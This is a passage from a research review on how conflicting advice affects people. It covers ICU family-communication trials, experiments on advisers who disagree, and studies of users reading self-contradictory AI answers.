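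Even an accurate count of contradictions would not show whether they led to worse decisions. A good decision for an unconscious patient is based on the patient's own wishes and a realistic view of the prognosis, but a relative can be satisfied with a decision based on neither. Rusinova and colleagues found that relatives with symptoms of depression were more satisfied than those without. The researchers could not explain this, but suggested that relatives may have felt it inappropriate to complain about free care.

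The question about difficult decisions in the survey by Hwang and colleagues comes closer, but difficulty is not always harmful. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation for a woman's mother, and another doctor expects it only to prolong the mother's suffering. The daughter will probably find the decision harder after hearing both doctors than if she had heard only the surgeon. But she may also ask better questions and make a choice closer to what her mother would have wanted.

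Staff might avoid contradictions by telling every family that nothing has changed, but relatives would then have less information to act on. One woman in the Iranian study said it worried her when staff gave this answer indifferently. The surveys do not record which advice relatives followed or whether it was right, so they cannot measure appropriate reliance.

The samples also leave out some of the relatives whose answers would matter most. Haave and colleagues sent out 165 questionnaires and received only 57 usable replies. For *Previous Intensive Care Unit Experience Improves Family Satisfaction With Decision‐Making*, Wang, Ho and Lin (2026) surveyed 100 relatives in Taiwan in 2018 but excluded cases with a potential medical dispute, which probably removed some of the least satisfied families.

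In both of these surveys, relatives of patients who had died gave higher ratings on some measures, so leaving them out would not necessarily make a hospital look better. In Norway, the 17 bereaved relatives rated the consistency of information higher than the other 40 did. In Taiwan, the average overall satisfaction score was 91.0 among relatives of the 14 patients who had died and 84.0 among the rest. Haave and colleagues cite the suggestion that staff may make an extra effort for families as death approaches.

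These groups are too small to predict what bereaved relatives elsewhere would say, and their higher ratings do not show that contradictions did them less harm. Hwang and colleagues also left out families of patients who died in the unit, who are the most likely to face decisions about ending treatment. The survey therefore excluded any relative who had to choose between two doctors who disagreed about continuing treatment, if the patient then died in the unit.

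## Trials of coordinated communication with intensive-care families

The surveys of relatives could not show whether contradictions had harmed them, because distressed relatives may have noticed more contradictions. Randomized trials avoid this problem because researchers randomly assign families, or whole ICUs, to either a new way of communicating or usual care, and then compare the two groups. Several trials have tested programmes in which staff coordinate what they tell relatives, so that disagreements are resolved before the family hears them.

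### Speaking with one voice

Many hospital teams try to agree on a prognosis and a plan before they speak to a family. In *NEO-SPEAK*, doctors who treat critically ill newborns described how they break bad news. They considered it crucial for the team, including nurses, to discuss differing recommendations before meeting the parents, because conflicting advice burdens both families and staff.

*Involvement of ICU families in decisions* describes how to run the family meeting. On the patient's third day, staff approach the relatives and arrange to meet the next day, or when several of them can attend. They choose a quiet room, turn off phones and pagers, and introduce themselves. They ask the relatives to describe the situation in their own words, and correct any errors. The doctors and nurses offer to answer later questions together, and arrange another meeting within 48 hours.

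Asking relatives to speak first can reveal contradictions that staff did not know about. If a son says the night nurse told him his father was waking up, the doctor can explain that patients sometimes open their eyes without being conscious.

*Making Family-Centered Care for Adults in the ICU a Reality* recommends that one staff member speak regularly with the family, and that this person's word count as official when relatives have received mixed messages. This can make the message consistent even if the staff still disagree. Suppose a nurse thinks a patient is not waking up because of a sedative, while the doctor suspects brain damage. If they discuss it, the doctor may stop the sedative and examine the patient again. If the doctor's word becomes official without that discussion, the family hears one account, but nobody tests the nurse's explanation.

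*Recovery after critical illness* cites a single-hospital study that provides some evidence for early meetings. After the hospital began holding family meetings on the third day, staff and relatives disagreed for fewer days, and patients left the ICU sooner. The study compared the periods before and after the change, so other changes at the hospital could also explain the improvement.

### Benefits for relatives of dying patients

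The largest benefits appeared in a French trial, *A communication strategy and brochure for relatives of patients dying* (2007). Researchers randomly assigned relatives of 126 dying patients in 22 ICUs to either the usual end-of-life meeting or a new format with a brochure on bereavement. They interviewed 108 of the relatives by phone 90 days after the death. Among those assigned to the new format, 45% had symptoms related to post-traumatic stress, compared with 69% of the others. Depression (29% against 56%) and anxiety (45% against 67%) were also less common.

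Both groups had a meeting, so the trial did not compare coordinated with uncoordinated staff. The new meetings typically lasted 30 minutes instead of 20, and relatives spoke for 14 minutes instead of 5, so staff probably spent most of the extra time listening. According to *Improving the intensive care experience from the perspectives of different stakeholders*, this kind of meeting encourages staff to value what relatives say, acknowledge their emotions, listen, understand the patient as a person, and invite questions, but none of these instructions concerns agreement among staff.

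A later French programme kept the doctor and nurse together. Kentish-Barnes, Chevret and colleagues, in *A three-step support strategy for relatives of patients dying*, tested it in a trial that assigned whole ICUs to the programme or to usual care. The trial covered 34 ICUs and 688 families, according to a summary for clinicians from the New England Journal of Medicine.

*Guiding intensive care physicians' communication and behavior towards bereaved relatives* (Kentish-Barnes, Chevret and Azoulay, 2018) sets out the plan for a programme in which the doctor and nurse met the relatives to prepare them for the death, visited the room while the patient was dying, and met the relatives again afterwards. Six months after the death, relatives in the programme had a lower risk of prolonged grief and of symptoms of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress.

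Having a doctor and nurse speak to a family together may have contributed to the benefit, because they have fewer chances to contradict each other and can both explain if they do. But staff also had communication training, and they encouraged relatives to talk to the patient and say goodbye, which may have helped with grief whether or not anyone had received conflicting information.

*Randomized Trial of Communication Facilitators to Reduce Family Distress* (Curtis, Treece and colleagues, 2016) enrolled patients at two American hospitals who had at least a 30% predicted risk of death. The facilitators, who were nurses or social workers, helped staff and families communicate and mediated conflicts. They also worked on communication within the ICU team, so they could have settled some disagreements before the family heard them.

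Curtis and colleagues found fewer symptoms of depression among relatives at six months, but no significant difference at three months. They found no significant difference in anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Because the benefit appeared for only one kind of symptom at one of two times, it could be due to chance. The programme also reduced costs and shortened stays, especially for patients who died.

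### Better communication without less distress

Larger trials improved ratings of communication but had little effect on distress. One such trial, PARTNER, covered 1,420 patients in five ICUs around Pittsburgh. Each unit began with usual care and switched to the new programme at a randomly assigned time. Four to six nurses in each unit took a 12-hour communication course, then met families every day and arranged meetings with the wider team within 48 hours and every five to seven days after that (Andersen, Chang and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a family support intervention on hospitalization costs and hospital readmissions*).

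Relatives in the programme rated the quality of communication at 69 out of 100, compared with 63 under usual care. Six months later, relatives' anxiety and depression were about the same in both groups. The programme cost about $170 per patient, and average hospital costs were $26,529, compared with $32,105 under usual care.

Patients who died in the ICU spent an average of 4.4 days there under the programme, compared with 6.8 days without it. Douglas White, who led the trial, suggested that better communication had let relatives choose comfort-focused care when it fitted the patient's values, according to The Hospitalist's *Glimpsing a path forward*. The Bottom Line's *PARTNER*, a 2018 critique from a website that reviews ICU research, offers the less favourable explanation that patients in the programme were older and sicker to begin with, and 38% of them died in hospital, compared with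 30% of the others. The critique also notes that researchers had six-month interviews for only 57% of the patients.

These explanations have different implications for any policy of giving consistent answers. A family that hears the same prognosis from everyone will probably find it easier to end treatment. This is good if the prognosis is right and the patient would have wanted treatment to stop, but agreement among staff could make a mistaken prognosis more persuasive.

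A Swiss trial produced a similar improvement in communication. In *Nurse-Led Family Support Intervention for Families of Critically Ill Patients*, Naef, Jeitziner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 16 ICUs to usual care or to support from specially trained family nurses. The nurses coordinated care for the family, offered emotional support and arranged meetings with doctors. The trial included 885 relatives.

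| Relatives' rating | Scale | Usual care | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with care | 0–100 | 79.4 | 81.8 |
| Communication with clinicians | 1–5 | 3.45 | 3.82 |
| Support from nurses | 14–70 | 39.3 | 48.4 |

The gain in satisfaction was less than half the 5.5 points the researchers had expected, and they call its clinical benefit uncertain. Satisfaction was already high under usual care, which left little room for improvement. Only 23% of families received every part of the programme on schedule. The programme's effects on relatives' mental health are still under study.

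*Effects of a structured communication strategy on anxiety, uncertainty and satisfaction* (Scott, 2021), a smaller Scottish study, compared 26 relatives who prepared for a structured family meeting with 26 who received usual care. Anxiety and uncertainty fell among those who prepared, but not by a statistically significant amount. The study did not assign relatives at random and was too small to detect a modest benefit.

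### When the coordinator becomes another voice

A coordinator can also be one more person for the family to listen to. *A randomised controlled trial of a nurse facilitator to promote communication* (Kentish-Barnes, Azoulay and colleagues, 2024) tested nurse facilitators with relatives of 385 patients in five French ICUs. The facilitators helped relatives prepare questions for the doctor, went with them to meetings and explained the information again afterwards. Their support continued for three months, even if the patient left the ICU.

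Families in the programme had a median of two formal meetings with the ICU team, compared with one under usual care, but they were no less depressed. One planned additional analysis suggested that they had more symptoms of depression. Kentish-Barnes and colleagues propose that the facilitators may have unintentionally distanced families from the ICU team. A benefit was also harder to show because usual care already included a routine meeting on the third day, where staff from several professions reviewed the patient's diagnosis, treatment and prognosis.

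This trial came closer than most to measuring the quality of decisions. Relatives said whether the patient would prioritise a longer life or comfort, and which of the two the current treatment favoured. At six months, the answers matched for 45% of patients in the programme and 44% of those outside it. But the researchers counted "don't know" as a mismatch, so these figures do not mean that more than half the patients received care they would have rejected.

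A US trial published in 2016 included 365 relatives of 256 patients who had needed a ventilator for at least a week. Specialists in palliative care, which focuses on comfort and support in serious illness, planned at least two meetings with each family and spoke to the ICU doctors beforehand about the patient's condition and prognosis. The Bottom Line reports that the meetings did not reduce anxiety or depression, and that symptoms of post-traumatic stress were worse.

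The table compares distress in the three trials that found no benefit. A negative difference means that relatives in the programme had fewer symptoms.

| Trial | Symptoms and scale | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNER, at 6 months | Anxiety and depression, 0–42 | −0.3 | −1.7 to 1.0 |
| French nurse facilitators, at 6 months | Depression, 0–21 | −0.5 | −1.6 to 0.5 |
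| Palliative-care meetings, at 3 months | Anxiety and depression, 0–42 | +0.8 | −0.9 to 2.6 |
| Palliative-care meetings, at 3 months | Post-traumatic stress, 0–88 | +4.6 | 0.01 to 9.1 |

The evidence of harm is weak, because the last interval almost includes zero and post-traumatic stress was not the trial's main outcome. But the harm has a plausible explanation. ICU doctors attended fewer than one in ten of the specialists' meetings, and the ICU team kept holding its own meetings with the same families. The researchers suggested that relatives may have received conflicting messages, which could have cancelled out any benefit. Discussing the prognosis may also have upset families who already knew enough.

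### Why the trials do not isolate consistency

These trials mainly measured distress and satisfaction, not how many contradictions families heard. The programmes also changed several things at once, since a relative who attends an extra meeting may receive more information, time and sympathy as well as a more consistent account.

Some of the benefit might come from reassurance alone, which staff can give even when they disagree about the prognosis. *Family meetings in palliative care* cites a study of 51 ICU family meetings and 169 relatives. Relatives were more satisfied when staff more often promised not to abandon the patient, said that the patient would not suffer, and supported the family's decisions.

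The trials that found no benefit do not show that consistency is unimportant either. Kentish-Barnes and colleagues argue that relatives' distress depends mostly on things that staff cannot change. *Primary palliative care recommendations for critical care clinicians* makes a similar point about satisfaction, noting that a family may be going through the worst thing that could happen to them. If a woman's distress comes mostly from fear of losing her husband, a consistent account of his illness may help her understand it without making her much less anxious.

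To isolate the effect of consistency, researchers could give every family equally long meetings with equally well-trained staff, and randomly assign some teams to agree on a prognosis beforehand. They would also need to record what staff said and follow the patients, to check whether the agreed prognoses were more accurate than the individual ones.

### The case for telling families

Relatives often want to know more about what might happen, even when staff cannot be sure. Krawczyk and Gallagher (2016), in *Communicating prognostic uncertainty in potential end-of-life contexts*, asked families about end-of-life care in hospital. Nearly half wanted more information about possible outcomes, including whether the patient was sick enough to die. Staff often explained uncertainty poorly or not at all, and some used confusing euphemisms.

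Families who said that staff had discussed the uncertainty with them were more satisfied with care, according to a summary of the same study in *Evaluation of an End-of-Life Essentials Online Education Module*. The discussion may not be the cause, since staff who discuss uncertainty may also communicate better in other ways.

*Shared Decision-Making for Patients with Stroke in Neurocritical Care*, a synthesis of 18 articles, describes a similar gap. Staff often hesitated to predict how a patient would recover, partly because they feared the prediction would influence the family's decision too much. Families wanted estimates to help them decide and plan, although they accepted that nobody could be certain.

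Doctors can mislead relatives by avoiding questions about a patient's prognosis. *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis* describes a trial that asked 302 relatives of people with severe lung disease to imagine that their family member was in intensive care. They watched videos in which an ICU doctor, who expected the patient to die, was asked what was most likely to happen. Relatives who saw the doctor answer indirectly or change the subject thought the doctor was more optimistic than did those who heard a direct answer. The researchers assigned the videos at random, so the doctor's response caused the difference, although relatives might react differently in a real emergency.

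Telling relatives that a prognosis is uncertain differs from telling them that staff disagree. A team can agree that a patient has an even chance of survival, or one doctor can be confident that the patient will recover while another is confident that the patient will die. When doctors disagree like this, relatives have to decide whom to believe and may begin to doubt everyone.

One relative in *Exploring the Experiences of Family Members When a Patient Is Admitted*, a review of research on severe brain injury, described how a nurse had made it clear that he disagreed with the doctors, which left the family second-guessing their decisions through "a whole night of torture". But the family seems to have learned of the disagreement from only one side. They might have coped better if the nurse and doctors had explained together where they differed and why. Some relatives in the review lost confidence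 when they sensed that staff were unsure, so even a careful explanation could reduce trust.

Families never hear about some disagreements between clinicians. The nurses in *Triggers of intensive care patients with palliative care needs from nurses’ perspective* wanted more say in decisions, especially to avoid prolonging life-sustaining treatment unnecessarily. They said ICU doctors did not always communicate openly with relatives or with nurses. A family may agree to more treatment without knowing that the patient's nurse has doubts about it. The interviews do not show how often this happens.

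Staff may also disagree about what treatment is for. According to *Surgical intensive care unit clinician estimates of the adequacy of communication*, some surgeons, ICU doctors and nurses see the main goal of care as preventing death, while others put more weight on preventing suffering. The answer depends on what the patient would want, so more medical evidence cannot settle the disagreement. Relatives may know the patient's wishes better than anyone on the staff, but if the team settles the question privately, they may not realise they had a choice.

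Staff can handle disagreements about facts differently from disagreements about values. If a doctor and a nurse disagree about a test result, they can check it before they speak to the family. If they agree that an operation would probably give the patient a few more months, mostly in hospital, but disagree about whether that is worthwhile, they can explain both views and ask the family what the patient would have chosen.

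### How far the comparison with AI goes

Relatives of an ICU patient can get conflicting answers from staff at one hospital, much as users can from one AI system, but agreement among hospital staff is usually better evidence than agreement among an AI system's repeated answers to the same prompt. A nurse may have watched the patient all night, while a surgeon has examined the wound and a radiologist has studied the scan. Their evidence is partly independent, although they may rely on the same mistaken note or assumption. Repeated answers to the same prompt don't draw on separate evidence in this way.

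Hospital staff can also become less independent in their judgments. In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, cancer clinicians discussed software that predicts whether a patient will die within six months. Some hoped it would make conversations about prognosis more uniform, and a social worker wanted the whole team to "share the same message". If every clinician relies on the same prediction, patients will hear fewer contradictions, but the whole team will repeat any error in it.

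Parallel instances of a model that read different documents are more like hospital staff. The system should combine their evidence before settling on an answer, as staff do in a good meeting.

Over several days, relatives can also learn which doctor explains things clearly, ask a nurse why she disagrees and return to her when the patient's condition changes. They can complain about a particular doctor, who may have to justify the advice. A user cannot build this kind of relationship with a sample. If the user asks why another sample gave a different answer, the model writes a new explanation without access to the other answer, unless the software supplies it. The people and companies behind the system are responsible for bad advice.

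Contradictions are harder for hospital staff to avoid than for an AI system. Families in the Swiss programme spent a median of more than four hours in total with its staff, and no team can meet before every phone call or bedside conversation. Software can compare several sampled answers before the user sees any of them, though this adds some computing and delay. This cannot prevent every contradiction, because the user may ask again in a new conversation, but it can catch many of the kind that hospital staff would discover only after a relative complained.

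Developers can also test the effect of disclosure more precisely than these hospital trials did. They can give two groups of users identically worded answers, tell only one group that other samples disagreed, and measure which group makes better decisions.

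## Experiments with human advisers who disagree

The hospital programmes changed staff training, the length of meetings and the consistency of the message at once. In an experiment, psychologists can give two groups the same facts and change only whether the advisers agree, so they can measure how disagreement itself affects confidence, trust and choices. But the participants usually judge invented or distant matters, such as a foreign country's economy, so they may react more mildly than a frightened relative would.

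### The judge-adviser design

Many experiments on advice use the judge-adviser design. A participant, the "judge", answers a question alone, sees what one or more advisers think, and then gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate how much weight the judge gave the advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a judge guesses that a bridge is 200 metres long, an adviser says 300, and the judge settles on 230. The judge moved 30 of the 100 metres towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.3. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it. Researchers need the first guess to distinguish a judge who followed the advice from one who already held the same view. If they also know the true length, they can check whether the judge relied on the advice appropriately. Judges tend to give good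 advice less weight than it deserves.

Outside the laboratory, people often never learn which adviser was right. Pescetelli and Yeung, in *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, tested whether people can then judge advisers by how well the advice matches their own first answers, especially confident ones. This strategy is reasonable for people whose confident answers are usually right, but a user who applied it to two conflicting answers from an AI system would pick the one they already believed.

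### Less confidence, even when averaging works

In *Confidence in aggregation of expert opinions*, Budescu and Rantilla (2000) modeled a person who receives probability forecasts from several equally well-informed experts and becomes less confident in the combined forecast as the experts' forecasts spread out. In *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, Budescu and Yu (2007) found that agreement among the advisers was one of the best predictors of confidence, along with how predictable the event seemed and how confident the advisers said they were.

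People combine advisers' forecasts fairly sensibly. In the two experiments of *The effects of asymmetry among advisors on the aggregation of their opinions*, participants' final estimates were close to a weighted average of the forecasts, and the weights depended on how much information each adviser had and on each adviser's past accuracy.

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. If t is the true value and x̄ is the average of the advisers' estimates xᵢ, then

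(x̄ − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

Suppose two advisers predict that 40% and 60% of voters will turn out, and turnout is 55%. Their squared errors are 225 and 25, which average 125. Each estimate is 10 points from the midpoint of 50%, so the last term is 100, and the squared error of the midpoint is 125 − 100 = 25. The midpoint is off by 5 points, the same as the better adviser, and the judge can use it without knowing which adviser is better.

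Some loss of confidence is justified, because two estimates that lie far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But the judge would be wrong to prefer advisers merely because they agree. If both had predicted 40%, the average would have been off by 15 points, and the judge would have had no sign of the error. In Cognition and Culture's online discussion *Decision-making for a social world*, the psychologist Ilan Yaniv calls agreement among advisers who draw on the same information "spurious consensus" and argues that it makes people too confident.

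### An agreed range or two conflicting numbers

Two doctors might both tell a patient that a treatment has between a 25% and a 75% chance of working, or one might say 25% and the other 75%. The patient has much the same information either way. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two sources that agreed on something vague to two equally believable sources that contradicted each other. They also considered the conflicting sources less credible.

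People clearly avoided conflict between sources when the possible outcome was good, but their preferences were split almost evenly when it was bad. If a bad outcome was likely, they tended to prefer conflict, perhaps because one of the sources then offered some hope. The loss of credibility did not depend on the outcome in this way.

Smithson proposes two reasons for conflict aversion. People may take a conflict as a sign that the sources are untrustworthy. A conflict also forces them to disagree with at least one source. When both sources give the same range, people are still uncertain, but they can agree with both.

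Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues looked for the same aversion in professionals in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise* (2011). In 2008, they asked 80 people who worked for US insurers, most of them actuaries, to set prices for insuring homes against a $100,000 loss from flood, hurricane or fire. Each participant received advice from two risk-modelling firms. In some scenarios, both firms estimated the yearly chance of a loss at 1%. In others, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. In the rest, one firm estimated 0.5% and the other 2%.

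For a one-year contract, the insurers charged about 25% more when the firms agreed on a range than when they agreed on 1%, and about 30% more when the firms disagreed. Much of the increase may be due to the midpoint of 0.5% and 2% being 1.25%, which would by itself justify a price 25% higher. Cabantous and colleagues adjusted for this and still found an aversion to uncertainty, but in doing so they subtracted an expected loss of $1,125, when the midpoint implies $1,250.

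The range and the conflict have the same midpoint, so comparing them avoids this problem. The table shows how much more the insurers charged for a conflict than for a range.

| Hazard | One-year contract | 20-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | +8.5% | +30.4% |
| Hurricane | +13.9% | +16.3% |
| Fire | −8.3% | −29.4% |
| All three | +4.5% | +2.7% |

Only the differences for fire were statistically significant, and they contradicted the prediction, because insurers charged less when the firms disagreed. Yet disagreement hurt the firms' reputations most in the fire scenario. When the firms agreed on 1%, 58% of insurers thought both had done their work very well, compared with 20% when the firms disagreed. Disagreement had no significant effect on this rating for floods and hurricanes.

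Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, which may be why they expected the firms to agree. A contradiction may therefore reduce an adviser's credibility more when the question seems to have a settled answer than when everybody finds it hard. Trust and behaviour also diverged in the fire scenario, where the insurers thought less of the firms but did not set more cautious prices.

More recent experiments suggest that conflict aversion depends on how researchers measure it. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023), in *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, offered people a choice between a guaranteed $5 and a gamble that could pay up to $120. Some gambles gave the chance of winning as a range, such as 25% to 75%. In others, two sources disagreed, with one putting the chance at 25% and the other at 75%. According to *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*,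 people treated the two kinds of gamble alike when the alternative was guaranteed money, but overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one when they had to choose between the two kinds with the same numbers.

Users of an AI assistant normally see only one version of an answer. If a designer shows people both versions and asks which they prefer, they may express a strong dislike of conflict that would hardly affect how they used either version alone.

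How certain each conflicting answer sounds can matter too. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012) found that when only some sources express certainty, people give those sources extra weight. If one sampled answer states a date without qualification and another hedges, a user may favour the unqualified answer even if it is wrong.

### Many reports from one origin

Advisers sometimes agree only because they all got their view from the same source. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people allow for this in five online experiments with 240 participants each. In the first, a baseline group read two invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving, one for and one against. The other participants read four articles for and one against. The four favourable articles cited four different experts for half of these participants and the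 same expert for the rest. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

The other experiments varied this design. The table shows how many points the four favourable reports added to the baseline group's rating.

| Experiment | Four different origins | One shared origin |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
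| News articles, with a question about the sources before the rating | +14 | +11 |
| News articles, read by people who had called separate sources more believable | +20 | +14 |
| Reports of a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first four experiments, one expert cited four times was almost as persuasive as four experts. Participants could pick out the names they had seen, so they had not overlooked the repetition. Readers might have assumed that journalists check an expert's credentials, so Yousif and colleagues also used student essays, and the result was the same.

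The fourth experiment's result is less clear. Before reading, half the participants said that articles with separate sources would be more believable, and the table includes only those participants. That left about 40 people in each group, so the 6-point gap could be real even though it was not statistically significant.

Participants did discount the repeated reports of a bear when all four articles relied on one student's claim. Anyone present can see a bear, but an economist has to infer a forecast from data, and readers may have suspected that all four economists used the same data. If so, it made sense to treat the four economists much like one.

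The psychologist Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues tested this explanation. The University of New South Wales page *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus* (2022) describes one of their experiments, in which 200 people read invented posts about a foreign election. When the posts made clear that the pollsters had worked separately and used different data, people gave more weight to several pollsters than to one pollster quoted by several outlets.

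People also get better at distinguishing independent sources from repeated ones as they see more posts. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people one post for and one against genetically modified crops, followed by nine more in favour, in sets of three. The first set raised confidence by similar amounts whether the posts cited different experts or repeated the same one. After that, confidence kept rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among those who saw the same one. The pattern was similar in a second experiment, where most posts opposed the crops. But many people may never make the distinction, since Connor Desai and colleagues cite an experiment by Alister and colleagues in which only 23% of participants consistently gave more weight to independent sources.

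FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat the original study, and it failed. People generally seem to discount copied claims less than they should, but it is too strong to say that they treat copied and independent claims alike.

Several answers from one model resemble several articles that cite the same expert, because they can all repeat the same error. An assistant that reports "all five of my answers agree" may therefore sound almost as convincing as five separate experts. Telling users that the answers came from one model might not help much, since participants in the experiments on Japan's economy could see that all four articles cited the same person.

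### Shared uncertainty and open conflict

Scientists and journalists face a similar choice when they tell the public about uncertain findings. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. They distinguished four kinds of uncertainty: gaps in knowledge, numerical ranges and probabilities, the general possibility that science will change, and disagreement among experts or conflicting evidence.

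Negative effects appeared in 17 of the 48 publications, and disagreement accounted for most of these effects. Gustafson and Rice's table includes a study of electromagnetic fields in which disagreement made scientific knowledge seem more certain, and one of chemical hazards in which a range increased trust but lowered the perceived expertise of the source. These are exceptions to their report that they found no case in which disagreement helped and none in which ranges or probabilities did harm.

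Some of the negative effects are not obviously harmful. In five of the 17 publications, the only negative effect listed is that people thought the experts were less certain, which is a reasonable conclusion from a report that experts disagree. The source or message lost credibility in only four. The effects also seem to be small on average. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and put the effect of disagreement at −0.12 standard deviations, so a typical person who read about a disagreement would score at about the 45th percentile of those who did not. Admitting gaps in knowledge increased credibility by 0.09 standard deviations.

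The effect of disagreement also depends on the topic. Gustafson and Rice (2019, *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*) tested all four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 people. Disagreement had some negative effects when the topic was climate change, but none when it was the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery.

People's existing opinions can reverse the effect. In one experiment in the 2020 review, a report that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents less so. Each group apparently accepted the side it already believed. In another, people who distrusted scientists became less supportive of an environmental policy when they read that more scientists agreed on it, possibly because they suspected collusion. An assistant whose answers always match might likewise fail to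 reassure someone who distrusts the company behind it.

Gustafson and Rice included only experiments in which a single message described the uncertainty. Their findings therefore apply more closely to an assistant that mentions in its answer that its samples disagreed than to one that gives opposite answers when a user asks twice.

### One adviser with two answers

In the experiments so far, the conflict was between different people or organisations, so a judge could blame one and keep trusting the other. The judge can't do this when a single adviser gives two answers. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017) studied how people interpret consistency, using a mathematical model and an experiment in which one participant acted on behalf of another. Consistent people tended to be more skilled, and others valued consistency for that reason, which gave people a motive to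 act consistently. An earlier version of the theory, in *Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011), describes consistency as a way to signal personal and intellectual strength.

An adviser's consistency is evidence of knowledge only if advisers who are guessing sometimes contradict themselves. Suppose half of all advisers know the answer to a yes-or-no question and always give it, while the other half guess at random each time they are asked. A guesser gives the same answer twice half the time. An adviser who repeats an answer therefore has a 67% chance of being one who knows (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25)), and one who contradicts himself must be guessing. But if guessers learn that people admire consistency and start repeating their first answer, the chance falls back to 50%. Likewise, a model's consistency is uninformative if the software always picks the top-scoring token.

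Changing one's mind can also be a sign of skill. A doctor who revises a prognosis after a new scan is more useful than one who doesn't, and anyone who penalised advisers for every change would reward stubbornness.

An unsure adviser can lower the risk of a contradiction by admitting the uncertainty at the start. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who rated confident advisers more highly than advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not penalise advisers for giving a range or a probability, or for saying that one event was more likely than another. When participants chose between two advisers, most preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. However, people disliked it when an adviser who otherwise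 seemed confident added "probably".

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) then tested confidence intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. In all but one of their studies, people chose the adviser's forecast over their own more often when it came with an interval, although not every difference was statistically significant. This helps users if the adviser's forecast is better than their own, but if it is worse, the interval may only make bad advice more persuasive.

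### Predictions for an AI that shows a conflict

If people treat AI systems like human advisers, an assistant that shows two conflicting numbers will lose more credibility than one that gives a range covering both. The loss should be greatest when the user expects a settled answer. For many estimates, giving a range also hides nothing important. If sampled answers put the cost of a car repair at $400, $450 and $600, the assistant can say "between $400 and $600."

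A range is misleading when the answers fall into separate groups. If half the answers give a medicine's dose as 5 mg and half as 50 mg, "5 to 50 mg" implies that 25 mg would be reasonable, although no answer supports it. Showing the user both doses would be safer, and having the system check the label would be safer still.

Yes-or-no answers can't be expressed as a range. An assistant could give a probability instead, but if it simply used the agreement rate as that probability, the user might find the figure persuasive without having good reason to believe it.

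Most of these experiments measured confidence, ratings or preferences rather than correct answers, so they are a better guide to whether users will trust an assistant that contradicts itself than to whether they will make good decisions with it. Smithson's two explanations predict different effects for AI. If conflict makes people suspicious of a source, it should do more damage when both answers come from the same system. If people mainly dislike disagreeing with someone, it should do less, because a user who rejects one of the system's two answers is not contradicting a person.

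## Experiments in which one AI system contradicts itself

When two human sources contradict each other, people consider both less credible, but an AI system's contradictory answers may come from a single source. Researchers have tested reactions to this by showing people conflicting passages, explanations that undermine the answers they accompany, and separate assessments of the same used car. People usually followed an AI system less often when it contradicted itself, but there is much weaker evidence that relying on it less improved their decisions.

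### Conflicting passages about Nobel prizes

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people in Britain and the United States which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The right answer was the United Kingdom, but only about 20% of people in a pilot study gave it. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote one passage with the right answer and another that wrongly named Germany. The researchers edited the passages to make the same points about each country's universities and research institutes, then added paraphrases of each passage.

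Participants first answered the question themselves. They then read one, two or three passages, supposedly by an AI assistant called Infomigo, answered three comprehension questions, and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale. There were 14 groups of 18 people, one for each possible sequence of right and wrong passages.

Inconsistent passages slightly lowered readers' ratings of the AI's capacity, by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23). One reader asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?" Others thought the reasoning still seemed sound. Some assumed that the AI had become confused or had read conflicting information, and did not realise that a model chooses its words partly at random.

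Inconsistency also appeared to raise comprehension scores by 0.13 standard deviations, but only after Lee and colleagues adjusted for other factors, including the share of passages that were right. The raw scores of people who read consistent and inconsistent passages were similar. The adjustment is problematic because passages conflicted exactly when some but not all of them were right. Consistent passages therefore never had the same share right as conflicting ones, so there was no true comparison group.

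The analysis of three passages avoided this problem by grouping readers according to whether the majority answer was right, which allowed a comparison between a two-to-one split and three passages that all gave the majority's answer. Inconsistency still lowered readers' ratings of the AI's capacity, but it had no significant effect on comprehension. Lee and colleagues suggest that three passages were too much to read closely and that people went with the majority. Another possibility is that inconsistency never improved comprehension, even with two passages.

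The effect on reliance is easier to interpret. The table shows how many people switched to the AI's answer, among those whose first answer differed from it. For split passages, "the AI's answer" means the majority answer.

| Passages | AI's answer was right | AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, split two to one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

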